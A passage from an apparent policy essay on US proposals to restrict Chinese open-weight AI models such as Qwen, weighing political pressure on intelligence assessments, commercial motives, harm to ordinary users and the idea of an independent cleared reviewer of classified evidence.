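Political pressure is another reason for caution. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after it had contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was fighting the politicisation of intelligence, but critics accused her of politicising it herself. The council also prepared the 2026 threat assessment. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* raises the concern that the administration may give the agencies'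 assessment little weight because its own policies differ from it. A government could therefore use secret evidence selectively, citing it only when it supports a ban.

The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and to have an American alternative. They may be right on both points, but a finding that also serves domestic companies' commercial interests needs more scrutiny.

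Investigations could also harm ordinary users. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Many people use Qwen because it is free and works well. If agencies treated that choice as suspicious, they would investigate many innocent people, and Chinese-Americans could be disproportionately suspected.

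A government could reduce some of these problems by letting an outsider with security clearance read the classified evidence. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who can see classified material and publishes reports on how the laws work. A similar reviewer could state whether the evidence for a restriction on open-weight models supports the government's claim, how many independent sources it comes from, and whether the public summary leaves out important doubts. Developers would still have to trust the reviewer without seeing the evidence themselves.
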